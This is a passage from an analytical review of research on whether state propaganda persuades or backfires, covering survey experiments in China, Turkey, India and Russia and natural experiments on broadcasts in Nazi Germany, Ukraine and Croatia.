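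These results count against taking the 2016 experiment to show what state propaganda generally does in China, because support rose slightly instead of falling. The average rise is clear only after adjusting for differences between the groups, which random assignment had left unbalanced on national pride. But the article about Xi's book raised support by about four points with or without the adjustment, and its boast of implausible popularity abroad closely resembles the gala report.

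### How solid the Chinese result is

Huang's sample was small, with about 150 people in each group. For the gala report, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.23 on the attitude index to a rise of 0.12, so the report may have had no effect or done about as much damage as the attack on Ren. Many of the other results are marginal. Huang compared three messages with the control group on seven measures, which makes 21 comparisons. Seven are significant at the usual 5 percent level, where chance alone would produce about one, and another five only at the 10 percent level. Those five include the effects of the poem and the gala report on protest. The evidence is stronger for the combined effect on protest and for the poem's effect on attitudes, which is more than three times its standard error.

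His respondents were also younger and better educated than most Chinese people, though they resembled the country's internet users in location and occupation. Some had surely seen the messages before, which would tend to shrink the measured effects. Huang gives a good reason to doubt that they were repeating criticism they had read online. The gala had attracted far more public mockery than the other two messages, but it had the weakest effect.

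A larger experiment had more mixed results. Yang and Zhu surveyed 3,314 people in December 2022, just after the Chinese government had abandoned its "Zero-COVID" lockdowns amid protests. Some respondents read hard propaganda for reopening, full of wooden slogans and commands, and others read a soft version that cited medical experts. Two more groups read a message from the previous month defending the lockdowns, in the same hard or soft style, before reading the message for reopening.

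All four estimated effects on people's opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic were negative, but neither of the hard treatments did significant damage, even with around 600 people per group. Only the soft messages that contradicted each other clearly lowered opinion, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. If a government quotes experts recommending lockdowns in November and reopening in December, readers have reason to doubt it. Commands don't raise this doubt because they aren't presented as resting on evidence.

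The hard message for reopening moved people toward the government's new policy by 0.17 points, and the soft one moved them by 0.25, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and Zhu suspect that respondents may just have felt freer to say what they already thought. Hard messages deterred protest only when they contradicted each other. On its own, the hard message for reopening made people more likely to think the state would regard protests against local lockdowns as rightful, and it had no clear effect on their willingness to join one.

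So a crude style alone doesn't reliably reduce support for a government. Many people wanted what the 2022 slogans called for, whereas the 2016 poem was meant to make them adore a politician. I would read these experiments differently if the poem had been tested again, but the later ones used other material.

### Chinese diplomats and Indian readers

Governments also send crude messages abroad, where they can't punish people for mocking them. Around 2020, some Chinese diplomats who insulted the United States and its allies on Twitter became known as "Wolf Warriors", after a series of patriotic action films. Mattingly and Sundquist (2022), in *When does public diplomacy work?*, showed real tweets by Chinese officials to 4,677 people in India. One group saw five friendly tweets, including news of Chinese donations to the Indian Red Cross. Another saw five that portrayed the United States as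 a threat to world peace, and a control group saw tweets about entertainment.

The researchers surveyed 2,319 people in early May 2020. In mid-June, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, and at least 20 Indians died. The researchers began a second round of 2,358 interviews two to two and a half days after the news broke, which let them test the same tweets on an audience that had suddenly become much more hostile.

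The friendly tweets improved opinions of China by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and did so again when Indians were mourning soldiers whom China had killed. The hostile tweets had no measurable effect in May. After the battle, they made Indians rate the Chinese people as less trustworthy and Chinese culture as less attractive, and think better of Americans. This is backfire in the strictest sense, because the tweets argued against the United States and moved readers towards it. Huang's poem about Xi's back lowered opinions of the government behind it, but nobody measured whether readers also thought less of what the poem praised.

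Mattingly and Sundquist had not planned for a battle, and they describe the backfire finding as exploratory. The friendly and hostile tweets also differed in subject as well as tone. The friendly ones told Indians about something China had done for India, while the hostile ones concerned a quarrel with a third country. A polite message about American foreign policy might have done just as badly. Hostile tweets are also unusual, making up only about 5 percent of what Chinese diplomats post, by one estimate.

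### Strongman videos in Turkey

It is easier to see who dislikes a message in Turkey, because citizens are sharply divided over President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and many state their views openly. *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, by Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, summarises two experiments there, along with related work in Venezuela and the United States. The first Turkish experiment had 2,312 respondents in the quiet weeks of late 2022, and the second had 3,974 during the heated election campaign of spring 2023. The researchers asked respondents how likely they were to vote for Erdoğan before showing them anything, and counted those who said it was unlikely as opponents.

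The treatment groups watched a three-minute government video that displayed national strength and made little attempt to argue. One video moved from the battle of Gallipoli to the failed coup of 2016, with a voice-over about a nation "unyielding in unity". The second experiment added another video, a march that invoked medieval victories and the founder of the Ottoman Empire. Control groups watched nature slideshows.

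The videos made Erdoğan's opponents angrier, by 0.45 to 0.50 SD, and more anxious, by 0.21 to 0.47 SD. These are large effects for three minutes of video. But the videos also increased opponents' sense of belonging to Turkish society, most clearly in the first experiment, where it rose by 0.31 SD. Among supporters, it rose by about 0.4 SD. Many opponents are also nationalists, and a film about Gallipoli may move them even when they resent Erdoğan, who commissioned it.

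In late 2022 the video made opponents six or seven percentage points less likely to say they would join an anti-government protest, much as in China. During the campaign this effect disappeared, although the videos made opponents just as angry and anxious as before. Lutscher and colleagues suggest that people who are already mobilised are harder to scare. Anger may also have counteracted the fear, since opponents seemed more willing to protest the angrier they became.

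Opponents who saw the video might have hidden their true intentions, because many of them thought the government was running the survey. Half thought so in the first experiment and 61 percent in the second, compared with fewer than a fifth in the control groups. To check for this, the researchers added a question to the second experiment that let respondents reveal a willingness to protest without admitting to it individually. They found no sign that opponents had held back when asked directly.

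The experiments measured feelings and intentions, so they don't show whether Erdoğan lost any support. Most of the people the videos angered had already decided against him. He may find that acceptable if the videos also stir up his own side. The march made people who planned to vote for his party more willing to attend a pro-government protest during the campaign, by 0.19 SD.

In the United States, where the threat is missing, displays of force backfired among the president's opponents. In *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?*, Lutscher and Donnay showed people from both political camps pairs of real images in June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, to test reactions to the Trump administration's displays of force. The coercive images made Trump's opponents more willing to protest, and his supporters did not seem put off. Americans have a constitutional right to protest,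 so the images added to opponents' grievances without giving them much more reason to be afraid.

### A Russian video that missed its audience

These experiments all measured what people said minutes after seeing a message. *Can Authoritarian Propaganda Compete with the Opposition on Social Media?* (Rochlitz, Schoors and Zakharov, 2023) came closer to real behaviour. Shortly before Russia's 2018 presidential election, the researchers telephoned 1,533 people in six medium-sized Russian cities and asked whom they planned to support. They told a random third about a new film, *The World Order 2018*, in which Vladimir Putin discussed his role in world politics, and texted them a YouTube link to it. Another third heard about a film by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on the hidden wealth of the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, and got a link to it. The rest got neither. About a week after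 the election, the researchers reached 862 of the same people and asked how they had voted.

The film about Putin was made for the internet. A leading state propagandist, Vladimir Solovyov, "leaked" it online ten days before the election, and state television advertised it but didn't show it until the voting was over. But the film had no effect overall, and no statistically clear effect among people who read news online. It raised the reported vote for Putin by 12 or 15 percentage points (the working paper gives both figures) among people who got their news only from television, newspapers and other traditional media.

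The film backfired among people who read news online and were already dissatisfied with the government, lowering their vote for Putin by 16 points. Dissatisfaction alone can't explain this, because the film raised his vote by 23 points among dissatisfied people who never got their news online. Navalny's film lowered Putin's vote by about 9 points among online readers and 10 among the others, so political videos could still sway online readers.

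These effects are surprisingly large for a phone call and a text message, and they come from small groups. Of the people reached again, only 212 relied entirely on traditional media, about 70 for each version of the call, and fewer still were dissatisfied. Their average age was about 58. I doubt that many of them followed a link to a ninety-minute film on YouTube. The caller's description of Putin "defending Russian interests" may have caused much of the effect, helped by the advertisements on television. Rochlitz and colleagues compared everyone who got the call, whether or not they watched, so the results can't separate the film's effect from these other influences.

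It's also debatable whether the film was crude. It was a long interview interspersed with comments from foreign leaders and analysts, which is closer to soft propaganda than to a poem about the General Secretary's back. If it did repel dissatisfied online readers, they may have been reacting to its obvious purpose, or to Putin himself, rather than to any clumsiness in how it was made.

### Who was put off

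Outside China, these messages mostly repelled people who already disliked the sender. They were opponents of Erdoğan and Trump, Indians whose country had just lost soldiers to the Chinese army, and dissatisfied Russians who could compare the official story with others online. This is roughly what one would expect if people judge an outlet by what they already believe. It also means that a government can lose respect among people who already thought poorly of it while its core audience enjoys the messages.

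Huang's subgroups don't fit this neatly. When he divided his respondents by education, political interest, national pride and belief in a strong government, every subgroup thought worse of the regime after at least one of the messages. The poem most clearly affected people with less education and less interest in politics, who presumably had fewer alternative sources of news, and those who saw less need for a strong government. The attack on Ren most clearly affected the opposite groups, including believers in a strong government, who ought to have been among the regime's natural supporters.

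Politically interested people may have seemed to react less to the poem only because the sample was small. Splitting a group of 150 in half leaves about 75 people, and an effect can easily reach statistical significance in one half and miss it in the other when the two halves don't really differ. A less likely explanation is that interested people had already read the poem and made up their minds, since they would have heard about Ren too. Huang's experiment is the only one of these to suggest that crude propaganda can put off a ruler's own supporters, and it had too few participants to show which supporters.

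## Experiments in which subtler state messages persuaded

State messages have been more persuasive in experiments when they entertained people or gave them reasons. But they mostly changed people's feelings about foreigners or views on a particular policy, and seldom improved opinions of the government at home.

In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022), Mattingly and Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China real clips from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and state newscasts. Each clip had drawn hundreds of thousands or millions of views, and all were about foreigners violating China's sovereignty. The clips made people angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still measurable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War.

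The clips didn't change people's opinion of the government's performance or their willingness to protest, so they neither did the damage that the poem about Xi did in 2016 nor deterred protest. The signalling theory would predict the lack of deterrence, since viewers learn little from a gripping drama about how the police would treat a protester.

Their message was also easier to accept than the poem's, because many Chinese people already resented Japan's wartime conduct. A crude film about the war might have made them just as angry. The experiments are therefore good evidence that soft propaganda can work, but weaker evidence that the softness is the reason.

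### A ridiculed news programme that changes minds

Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, found that videos in the style of Xinwen Lianbo, the seven o'clock news, persuaded viewers, even though Huang gives the program as an example of propaganda people ridicule. They made six short videos with the help of Chinese media professionals. Nobody told the viewers that the videos gave the Party's position, but the format implied it.

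The 830 participants came from 26 provinces. Each watched one video about reforming state-owned companies and another about China's dispute with the Philippines in the South China Sea. One version of the first video argued for market reform on grounds of efficiency, a second argued for the state's role on grounds of public interest, and a third gave only basic facts.

Jinwen Wu, who replicated the analysis under Xu's supervision, reports that the market version moved people about 0.3 points towards reform on a three-point scale, while the public-interest version moved them about 0.3 points the other way. On an index of nine related questions, the shifts were 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. The videos about the Philippines also changed opinions. The effects had lasted when the researchers questioned 353 of the participants again two days later. People's earlier opinions seemed to make no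 difference, but with only about 275 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between groups.

People can laugh at a programme and still take their views on state-owned companies from it, partly because their attitude to the programme is separate from their attitude to the policies it discusses. Huang was describing what people think of the programme and the government behind it, whereas Pan and colleagues asked about policies on which many viewers probably had no firm opinion. Someone who finds the newsreaders absurd may still think that an argument about efficiency makes sense.

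The videos also gave reasons, including an appeal to efficiency, which a newsreader's stiff delivery doesn't by itself make crude. If crudeness depends on the message rather than the delivery, the videos carried soft messages in a format known for hard propaganda.

Viewers may also have simply learned the official position and adopted it. Yang and Zhu favour this explanation for their own results, because commands to end China's lockdowns moved opinion about as far as quotations from medical experts did. Wu reports that both videos about the Philippines, one conciliatory and one hawkish, made people more favourable to state control of the economy, which also suggests that people were responding to more than the arguments. Pan and colleagues think both videos may have reminded viewers of the state's role in defending national interests.

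Whichever explanation is right, a researcher can't predict a channel's effects by labeling all of it hard or soft, because the same bulletin might carry a ridiculous tribute to the leader and a persuasive item about steel mills.

### When readers suspect a sponsor

Chinese internet users often accuse people who defend the government online of belonging to the "fifty-cent army", commenters the state hires to pose as ordinary citizens. The reasoning, according to one popular answer on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, is that taxpayers fund the government to do a good job, so only its relatives and people who benefit from it would take the time to praise it.

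In *How Propaganda Moderates the Influence of Opinion Leaders on Social Media* (2018), Huang, Wang and Shao tested whether this suspicion makes praise less persuasive. (This is He Huang, not the Huang who studied hard propaganda.) In September 2016, they asked 1,326 internet users in Beijing to read about the city's new plan for residential registration, followed by a short comment that either supported or criticised it. Some readers saw the comment without a name. Others saw it attributed to He Weifang, a law professor known for liberal, pro-Western views, or to Kong Qingdong, a literature professor known for supporting Communist Party rule. Each professor had around two or three million followers on the social network Weibo. The table gives readers' average approval of the plan on a scale from 1 to 5.

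| Source of the comment | Comment supports the plan | Comment criticises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| He Weifang (liberal) | 2.63 | 2.50 |
| Kong Qingdong (pro-Party) | 2.94 | 2.59 |

When the comment was unattributed, it had the same effect whichever side it took. Criticism from either professor lowered approval. Praise from Kong had no effect, while praise from He Weifang lowered approval by about 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that opinion leaders influence readers only when readers don't think they are part of a propaganda campaign, and that readers who suspect they are may shift their views in the opposite direction.

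But the experiment didn't measure suspicion. Huang and colleagues didn't tell readers that the government was behind a comment, or ask them whether they thought so. They assumed that readers would take a supportive comment for propaganda, and inferred the rest from how approval changed.

Kong's results can be explained by his reputation alone. Readers expect a loyal supporter to praise a government plan, so they learn little from his praise and are surprised by his criticism. He Weifang's results are stranger, because attaching his name to the comment lowered approval by a similar amount whichever side he took. Perhaps the name of a famous Party critic put readers in a critical mood regardless of what he said.

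His praise gives some support to the idea that readers were suspicious. He had no obvious reason to flatter the government, so if readers had thought he was sincere, his comment should have been the most persuasive in the experiment. It did worse than anonymous praise. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers thought somebody had pressured him into it, and a plan that needs forced endorsements is presumably not a very good one.

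The participants were also unusually well educated. When the researchers reweighted the results to match the education levels of Beijing's population, the effect of He Weifang's name on approval disappeared. That calculation relied heavily on 18 people with a junior high school education or less, so it isn't conclusive either.

A newspaper with a secret owner is a closer precedent for a hidden sponsor. *Propaganda by Proxy* (2024) studies autocrats who control private news outlets through intermediaries. In surveys in four sub-Saharan African countries, the vast majority of people in autocracies couldn't tell which private outlets belonged to intermediaries. In field experiments, concealing the ownership made the government's opponents more likely to follow these outlets and to believe their pro-government coverage.

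Those opponents are the people crude propaganda tends to put off, and they would presumably discount the coverage if they knew who owned the outlet. Hiding the ownership also helps the owner reach them, since opponents who recognise a state newspaper may never open it.

### Chinese messages for foreign audiences

In 2022, researchers at Yale University tested Chinese and US state media in 19 countries on six continents. One of them introduced the experiment in The Diplomat (2024). Yang and Zhu summarise its result as showing that Chinese propaganda can convince a global audience that the "China model" is superior to the American one. Openly official media can evidently persuade people over whom the state has no power, although commentators have often called China's overseas media campaign an expensive failure.

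Two members of that team later helped run an experiment in which Chinese state media backfired. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some saw real videos from Chinese state accounts, others saw videos from influencers who praise China, and a third group saw nothing about China or politics. Four-fifths of the participants could skip any video, as on the real app.

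The influencers' videos improved opinions of China by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale for each extra minute watched, and also improved views of its economy, culture and political system. The researchers had expected state media to improve opinions too, but it lowered them by about 0.05 points a minute and made viewers angrier. The smaller group who couldn't skip videos also thought less of China after watching state media, but that drop could be due to chance.

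When participants could skip videos, they watched an average of 27 percent of each state video and 28 percent of each influencer video, compared with 20 percent for videos from TikTok's most popular entertainment accounts. State media therefore wasn't doing worse because people skipped it.

The two kinds of video had different subjects, though. The most persuasive influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and new infrastructure. The state media videos with the worst effects criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power, and included clips of China's foreign ministry attacking American policy. Incerti and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. An influencer who criticised the United States might have done as badly, and a state channel might have done well with a tour of Shanghai. The results from India, where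 friendly tweets from Chinese officials worked and hostile ones backfired after a border battle, suggest that hostility was at least part of the problem.

The researchers identified 204 influencer accounts by looking for frequent and favourable videos about China. They did not establish that the Chinese government paid any of them, so the influencers should not all be treated as covert agents. They estimate that such content earns its makers a median of $400 to $800 a month, which gives people a reason to produce it without a sponsor. For ethical reasons, the researchers told every participant beforehand that the app might show content from the Chinese government. The influencers still persuaded people, though the warning didn't identify any particular video.

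Using foreign messengers may not make propaganda much more persuasive. Sympathetic Westerners often appear in Russian and Chinese propaganda, but the subtitle of *Authoritarian Persuasion at Home and Abroad* (2026) calls them only partially effective. Incerti and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of Chinese influencers and those of American or European ones. In their one test of behaviour, four minutes of either kind of video did not affect whether people signed a petition commemorating the victims of the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square and condemning the Chinese government.

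### People who would rather not watch

Experiments usually show propaganda to people who might never have chosen it. Only 55 to 60 million people watch Xinwen Lianbo at seven o'clock on a given evening, which is under 5 percent of Chinese people with access to television. Most of Pan and colleagues' participants would presumably not have been watching outside the experiment.

Shen (2025), in *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, used six survey experiments to study the difference between people who choose propaganda and people who avoid it. Her design, which comes from the political scientists Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski, randomly assigns some people to read propaganda and others to read ordinary news, and lets the rest choose. Suppose a share $s$ of the last group choose propaganda. If the average support for the government is $F$ among people who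 had to read propaganda, $N$ among those who had to read other news and $C$ among those who chose, then

$$\text{effect on avoiders} = \frac{F - C}{1 - s} \qquad \text{effect on choosers} = \frac{C - N}{s}$$

The group that had to read propaganda and the group that could choose differ only in what the avoiders read, so the gap between $F$ and $C$ must come from the avoiders. As an invented example, suppose 40 percent choose propaganda and average support is 60 for $F$, 55 for $N$ and 56 for $C$. Then propaganda raises support by 6.7 points among avoiders and only 2.5 points among choosers.

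Shen had predicted that avoiders would react against propaganda and be less persuaded by it than choosers, but it had a larger effect on avoiders' support for the regime. It also had a larger effect on how important and understandable they found the issue. She suggests that avoiders may have persuaded themselves that their compulsory reading was worthwhile. A simpler explanation is that people who choose propaganda already agree with it, so their support has less room to grow.

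These results are another problem for the theory that people resist messages they don't want. But the method assumes that having a choice doesn't itself change people's answers, and according to reactance theory it might. Even if the effects are real, they are of little use to a propagandist when the people who would rather avoid the message can do so. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern for CGTN, China's international news channel, which most persuades the people least likely to watch it.

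A government whose crude propaganda backfires could try making it more entertaining. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025), an early working paper posted online by the Harvard-Yenching Institute, tested this approach. Chinese state media had been trying it for years. In seven million Weibo posts by 96 official accounts, the share offering uplifting "positive energy" stories rose from at most 5 percent in 2009 to about 21 percent in 2023.

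Zhang and Liu first showed people two headlines and asked which article they would read, if either. When the alternative was a story about the American economy, 49 percent chose a serious headline announcing that all of China's 832 poorest counties had escaped poverty. The share fell to 24 percent when the researchers replaced that headline with a chattier one about a helicopter that helped build a road. In another comparison, a headline about a meteor shower drew readers away from the serious propaganda without increasing the total number who chose an article.

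Participants then received a randomly chosen article, regardless of their preference. Readers of either version, serious or chatty, felt no closer to the government than people who had read nothing.

Zhang and Liu then combined the two stages to estimate what would happen if readers could leave. For articles about the 2022 Winter Olympics, replacing serious content with chatty propaganda and entertainment raised people's warmth towards the United States from 34 to 41 on a hundred-point scale. They say the propaganda was meant to criticise America, so the softer version would have done worse. They call the difference statistically significant, but each average has a standard error of about 3 points. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

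The evidence for a loss of readers is more convincing, although a headline about a helicopter differs from one about poverty in subject as well as tone. Zhang and Liu say that the people who prefer serious propaganda are the ones it persuades, which is hard to reconcile with Shen's results. They also found that these readers are older, poorer and less educated than average.

### When the message changes, or everyone has heard it

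The reasons a government gives now limit what it can argue later, and China's government lost some approval when expert advice on lockdowns was contradictory. Yang and Zhu point out that the more convincing the first argument is, the harder it is to argue the opposite afterward. They cite research showing that China keeps its hard propaganda mainly in print and puts soft propaganda on social media, where it can delete outdated posts.

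Pan and colleagues' experiment wouldn't have picked up this cost, because each person saw a video for only one side of an issue. Yang and Zhu also think the literature as a whole makes propaganda look too effective, because most researchers run their experiments in calm periods, when people have little reason to examine official claims closely.

A message can also fail because it is already familiar. For *Framing Foreign Aid* (2026), Shuyuan Shen and Shuyan Huang recruited 2,959 people in China in early 2026 for an experiment on Chinese foreign aid. (Neither wrote any of the other studies cited here by a Shen or a Huang.) They adapted short texts from People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. The texts presented foreign aid as good for the Chinese economy, as a source of global influence or as a humanitarian duty. Half of the versions named People's Daily as the source.

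None of the texts clearly increased support for foreign aid. Average support was already about 7 out of 10, which left most people room to become more supportive. Shen and Huang think their participants were already familiar with such messages, since more than a third said they often came across news about Chinese aid. The texts seemed to have more effect on people who never saw such news, but very few participants were in that group.

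The experiment had 14 groups of around 210 people each. The researchers would probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.3 SD that Pan and colleagues found, but might well have missed one half that size. Frequent readers of aid news did support aid more. This could mean that years of propaganda had worked before the experiment began, or just that supporters of aid are more interested in reading about it.

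Naming People's Daily as the source made no clear difference either. The message had hardly any effect to begin with, so the label could not have weakened it much, even if people discount messages as soon as they recognise the source. Readers might also have recognised the newspaper's style without the label. So we can learn little from this result about how a label would affect a persuasive message.

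### How few experiments compare hard with soft

These experiments don't establish that a government would persuade more people by softening a crude message. To test that, researchers have to show similar people crude and subtle versions of the same argument, and *Doublespeak*, a paper on Chinese propaganda during policy changes, notes that few have directly compared the two.

Yang and Zhu came closest to comparing crude and subtle messages directly. They tested hard and soft messages about the same policy from the same news agency, and found no clear difference in how much the two styles changed people's views of the policy. Zhang and Liu compared serious articles with chatty ones that had headlines full of exclamation marks, which aren't particularly subtle, and the serious articles weren't necessarily crude. Incerti and colleagues found influencers clearly more persuasive than state media,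 but the two groups of videos differed in speaker, content and style.

Comparing results from separate experiments is even less reliable. The experiments on the poem about Xi and those on the nationalist dramas differ in subject, medium, year and outcome measured, and any of these differences could explain why the poem backfired and the dramas worked.

Two research teams presented pooled analyses in April 2026. One combines 36 studies on whether Chinese propaganda persuades and is, by its own account, the first meta-analysis of survey experiments on authoritarian propaganda. The other, *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, reanalyses earlier experiments and concludes that propaganda is about equally good at improving evaluations of a regime's performance and shifting policy views across many audiences and settings. The conference summaries don't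 separate results for hard and soft messages.

The second analysis is more favourable to propaganda than many of the individual experiments, and it fits poorly with the results for both the dramas and the poem. But an average across many experiments can be positive even if a few crude messages backfire, especially if researchers have mostly tested ordinary ones. Pooling experiments can't show how much crudeness reduces persuasion unless enough of them varied how crude the messages were.

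## What state broadcasts did to real audiences

Unlike the messages in a survey experiment, state broadcasts reach the same households for years, and people can change the station or turn it off. Researchers can rarely decide who receives a station, but hills and forests block radio and television signals in patterns that often have little to do with politics. Researchers can therefore compare places that receive a government's broadcasts with similar places nearby that don't.

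### How a hill can replace random assignment

Suppose two villages with similar farms, incomes and voting histories are each thirty kilometres from a transmitter, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. If their votes diverge after the station starts carrying political news, the station is a likely reason. A study that uses an accident of geography or timing in place of random assignment is called a natural experiment.

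The comparison is misleading if the ridge affects politics in some way other than by blocking the signal. Villages behind hills may be poorer, or a government may have built its transmitters where it had most to gain. Researchers can partly correct for this by calculating how strong the signal would be without obstacles, then comparing places where that figure is the same but the terrain weakens the signal by different amounts. They can also check whether villages that receive a station that should have no effect, such as a foreign-language music station, vote differently too. If they do, something other than the broadcasts probably explains the pattern.

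A signal map shows only who could have listened, so the basic result is an intent-to-treat effect. To calculate a persuasion rate, researchers also need to know how many people tuned in.

### German radio under two governments

In the late 1920s, Germany's democratic Weimar government began broadcasting political news favourable to itself on the radio. Nazi support was growing, but *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that it grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government used radio in the campaign for the 5 March election, the last competitive one, and this time radio helped the Nazis.

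That reversal is the best feature of the study, because a fixed difference between towns with good and poor reception, such as wealth or modernity, can't easily explain why radio held the Nazis back under one government and helped them under the next. Another explanation would have to involve something about the towns with good reception that began to favour the Nazis just as the Nazis took over the stations. The violence and arrests of early 1933 could be one, but only if they affected towns with radio more than towns without it.

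Radio also helped the Nazis recruit party members while they were consolidating their dictatorship. This is weaker evidence of persuasion, because membership records don't show why people joined. A German who joined in the spring of 1933 might have come to believe what he heard, or he might have concluded from it that the party would be handing out jobs.

Later the broadcasts incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities, but only in some places. Adena and colleagues found the largest effects where antisemitism had historically been strong. Where it had been weak, the broadcasts led people to do less of what the regime wanted than people in similar places that the radio didn't reach.

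Nazi propaganda against Jews was very crude, and it worked on the people who were most receptive to it. It also backfired among other people, even though they lived under a dictatorship and had good reason to be afraid. This is easier to understand given that the regime wanted people to volunteer their help, and fear is much better at suppressing open resistance than at producing volunteers. Marching against the government in 1936 would have been suicidal, but a man who loathed the broadcasts could choose not to denounce his neighbour, and nobody would know.

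### Russian television in Ukraine

The German study compares places that differed in their prejudices decades or centuries earlier. In Ukraine, past election results give a more recent measure of people's views before they watched. Russian analogue television crosses the border, and some Ukrainian settlements receive a good picture while their neighbours get none. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) uses this difference in reception to study the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014. President Yanukovych had just abandoned his office, Russia had annexed Crimea, and a separatist war was starting in the east, so nearly all viewers must have known whose side Russian state television was on.

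Politicians opposed to Ukraine's new government won more votes in places that received Russian state broadcasts. But the gain came from voters already inclined toward Russia, as judged by past support for pro-Russian candidates. Voters inclined against Russia either did not respond or moved away from its position. The same pattern appeared in precinct results and in surveys of individuals.

Broadcasts could persuade people who already agreed with them by keeping their support. In 2014, somebody who had always voted for pro-Russian candidates had new reasons to stop, since Russia had just taken part of Ukraine. If a broadcast kept such voters loyal, pro-Russian candidates would do better where people heard it than in villages where nobody did. Peisakhin and Rozenas also used their survey to test whether television had only got these people to the polls, and found that the broadcasts had changed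 attitudes as well.

The overall result therefore depended on who lived within range. In an invented example, a channel wins 10 votes from every 100 sympathetic voters and loses 5 from every 100 hostile ones. Where 70 percent of voters are sympathetic, it gains 5.5 votes per 100. Where only 20 percent are, it loses 2. Two researchers studying the same broadcast in these two places could honestly report opposite results, one that propaganda works and the other that it backfires.

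The study covered an area that had historically supported pro-Russian candidates, so its positive average is weak evidence about Lviv or Kyiv. *The limitations of Russian propaganda in Ukraine* (Szostek, 2014) reports that about 30 percent of people across the country trusted Pervyy Kanal, Russia's leading state channel, compared with 62 percent in the east.

The two groups ended up further apart than they started. A government that wanted a divided Ukraine would have been fairly pleased with that result, but one that wanted a friendly majority across the whole country could have done badly.

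### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Serbian state radio increased the vote for Croatian ultranationalists, which its editors presumably did not intend. Serbs and Croats fought a war from 1991 to 1995 that killed about 20,000 people, most of them civilians. Their spoken languages differ about as much as British and American English, so Croats near the border can follow Serbian radio. Stations run by the state broadcaster, RTS, had an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity, and they devoted 9 percent of their coverage to neighbouring countries, mostly to war and war crimes there.

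For *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011) took an ordinary portable radio to 139 Croatian villages. Near the church or war monument in each village, two people judged whether any station from RTS, Serbia's public broadcaster, was clear enough to listen to. At least one was clear enough in 16 villages. In a 2012 draft, DellaVigna and colleagues report that extreme nationalist parties won 2.3 percentage points more of the 2007 vote in those villages, after adjusting for geography, population and war history. That is a large increase, since these parties usually won about 7 percent.

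Many Croats listened to Serbian radio where they could receive the state broadcaster, RTS. In a survey of 70 people on the main streets of nine villages, only 26 percent said they never listened to Serbian radio in places where the researchers' receiver had picked up RTS, compared with 62 percent elsewhere. People who liked Serbian music were more likely to tune in, and some popular singers from the old Yugoslavia were hard to hear in public in Croatia. Croats who tuned in for the songs also heard the news. Entertainment thus widened the audience for the political content, as advocates of soft propaganda would hope, but that content pushed some of those listeners toward Croatian nationalism.

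These figures allow a calculation of how strongly the broadcasts affected listeners. Out of 1,000 registered voters in a village with reception, about 562 voted. An increase of 2.26 percentage points, the unrounded estimate, is then 12.7 extra votes for the extreme nationalists. The street survey implies that reception added about 313 listeners, of whom 5.7 percent would have voted for these parties anyway. That leaves 295 people to win over, and

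$$f = \frac{12.7}{295} \approx 4.3\%$$

This is the persuasion rate introduced earlier, but the name is misleading here because the votes went to the broadcasters' enemies. The rate is also less precise than it looks, because the figure of 313 listeners comes from interviews with 70 people. If reception had added only half as many listeners, the rate would be twice as high. DellaVigna and colleagues put the rate at 3 to 4 percent in their 2013 revision, and note that this is at the low end of what media achieve with their intended audiences.

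Serbian radio reception also raised the chance of finding graffiti of the "Kill a Serb" kind in the village centre by 35 to 40 percentage points. With 16 villages, that means about six more with offensive slogans, which is worrying, but the sample is too small to be sure of the exact size of the effect. The voting result doesn't depend on one unusual village, and it holds after controlling for driving time to Serbia and nearby battles. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on the nationalist vote. The effect of Serbian radio shrank but stayed in the same direction after accounting for how strong the signal would have been without obstacles.

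The 2011 election shows much the same pattern as 2007, but the evidence for 2003 is weak, possibly because the data are poorer. The researchers measured reception in 2009 and 2010 and had to assume it was the same when people voted, which seems reasonable since the transmitters hadn't changed.

Some Croats may have reacted in the opposite direction. Reception reduced the vote for the moderate nationalists, and in some of the analyses it increased the vote for the Social Democrats, the major party most neutral towards Serbia. Most of the extreme parties' gains probably came from moderate nationalists who hardened, but if the Social Democratic gain is real, the electorate spread out in both directions, a little like Ukraine's. Reception tended to have a smaller effect on the extreme vote in villages that had suffered more in the war. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that people there already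 had memories too vivid to need reminding by the radio.

The team played recordings to 80 ethnic Croatian students in Vukovar, a city that Serbian forces had occupied, to find out what in the broadcasts offended listeners. One group heard only Croatian radio. Another heard some Croatian news followed by RTS news and Serbian songs, and a third heard the same Croatian news with material from B92, an independent Serbian station that was more neutral towards Croats. Both recordings with Serbian material made students more hostile to Serbs, and the RTS recording had the larger effect. Neither changed their views of Bosnians or Hungarians.

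None of the news items in the experiment mentioned the war, but one of the RTS songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. The song quite possibly did more damage than the news. It made no argument that anybody could rebut, so listeners seem more likely to have heard an insult, and taken it as evidence of what their neighbours still think, than to have argued back.

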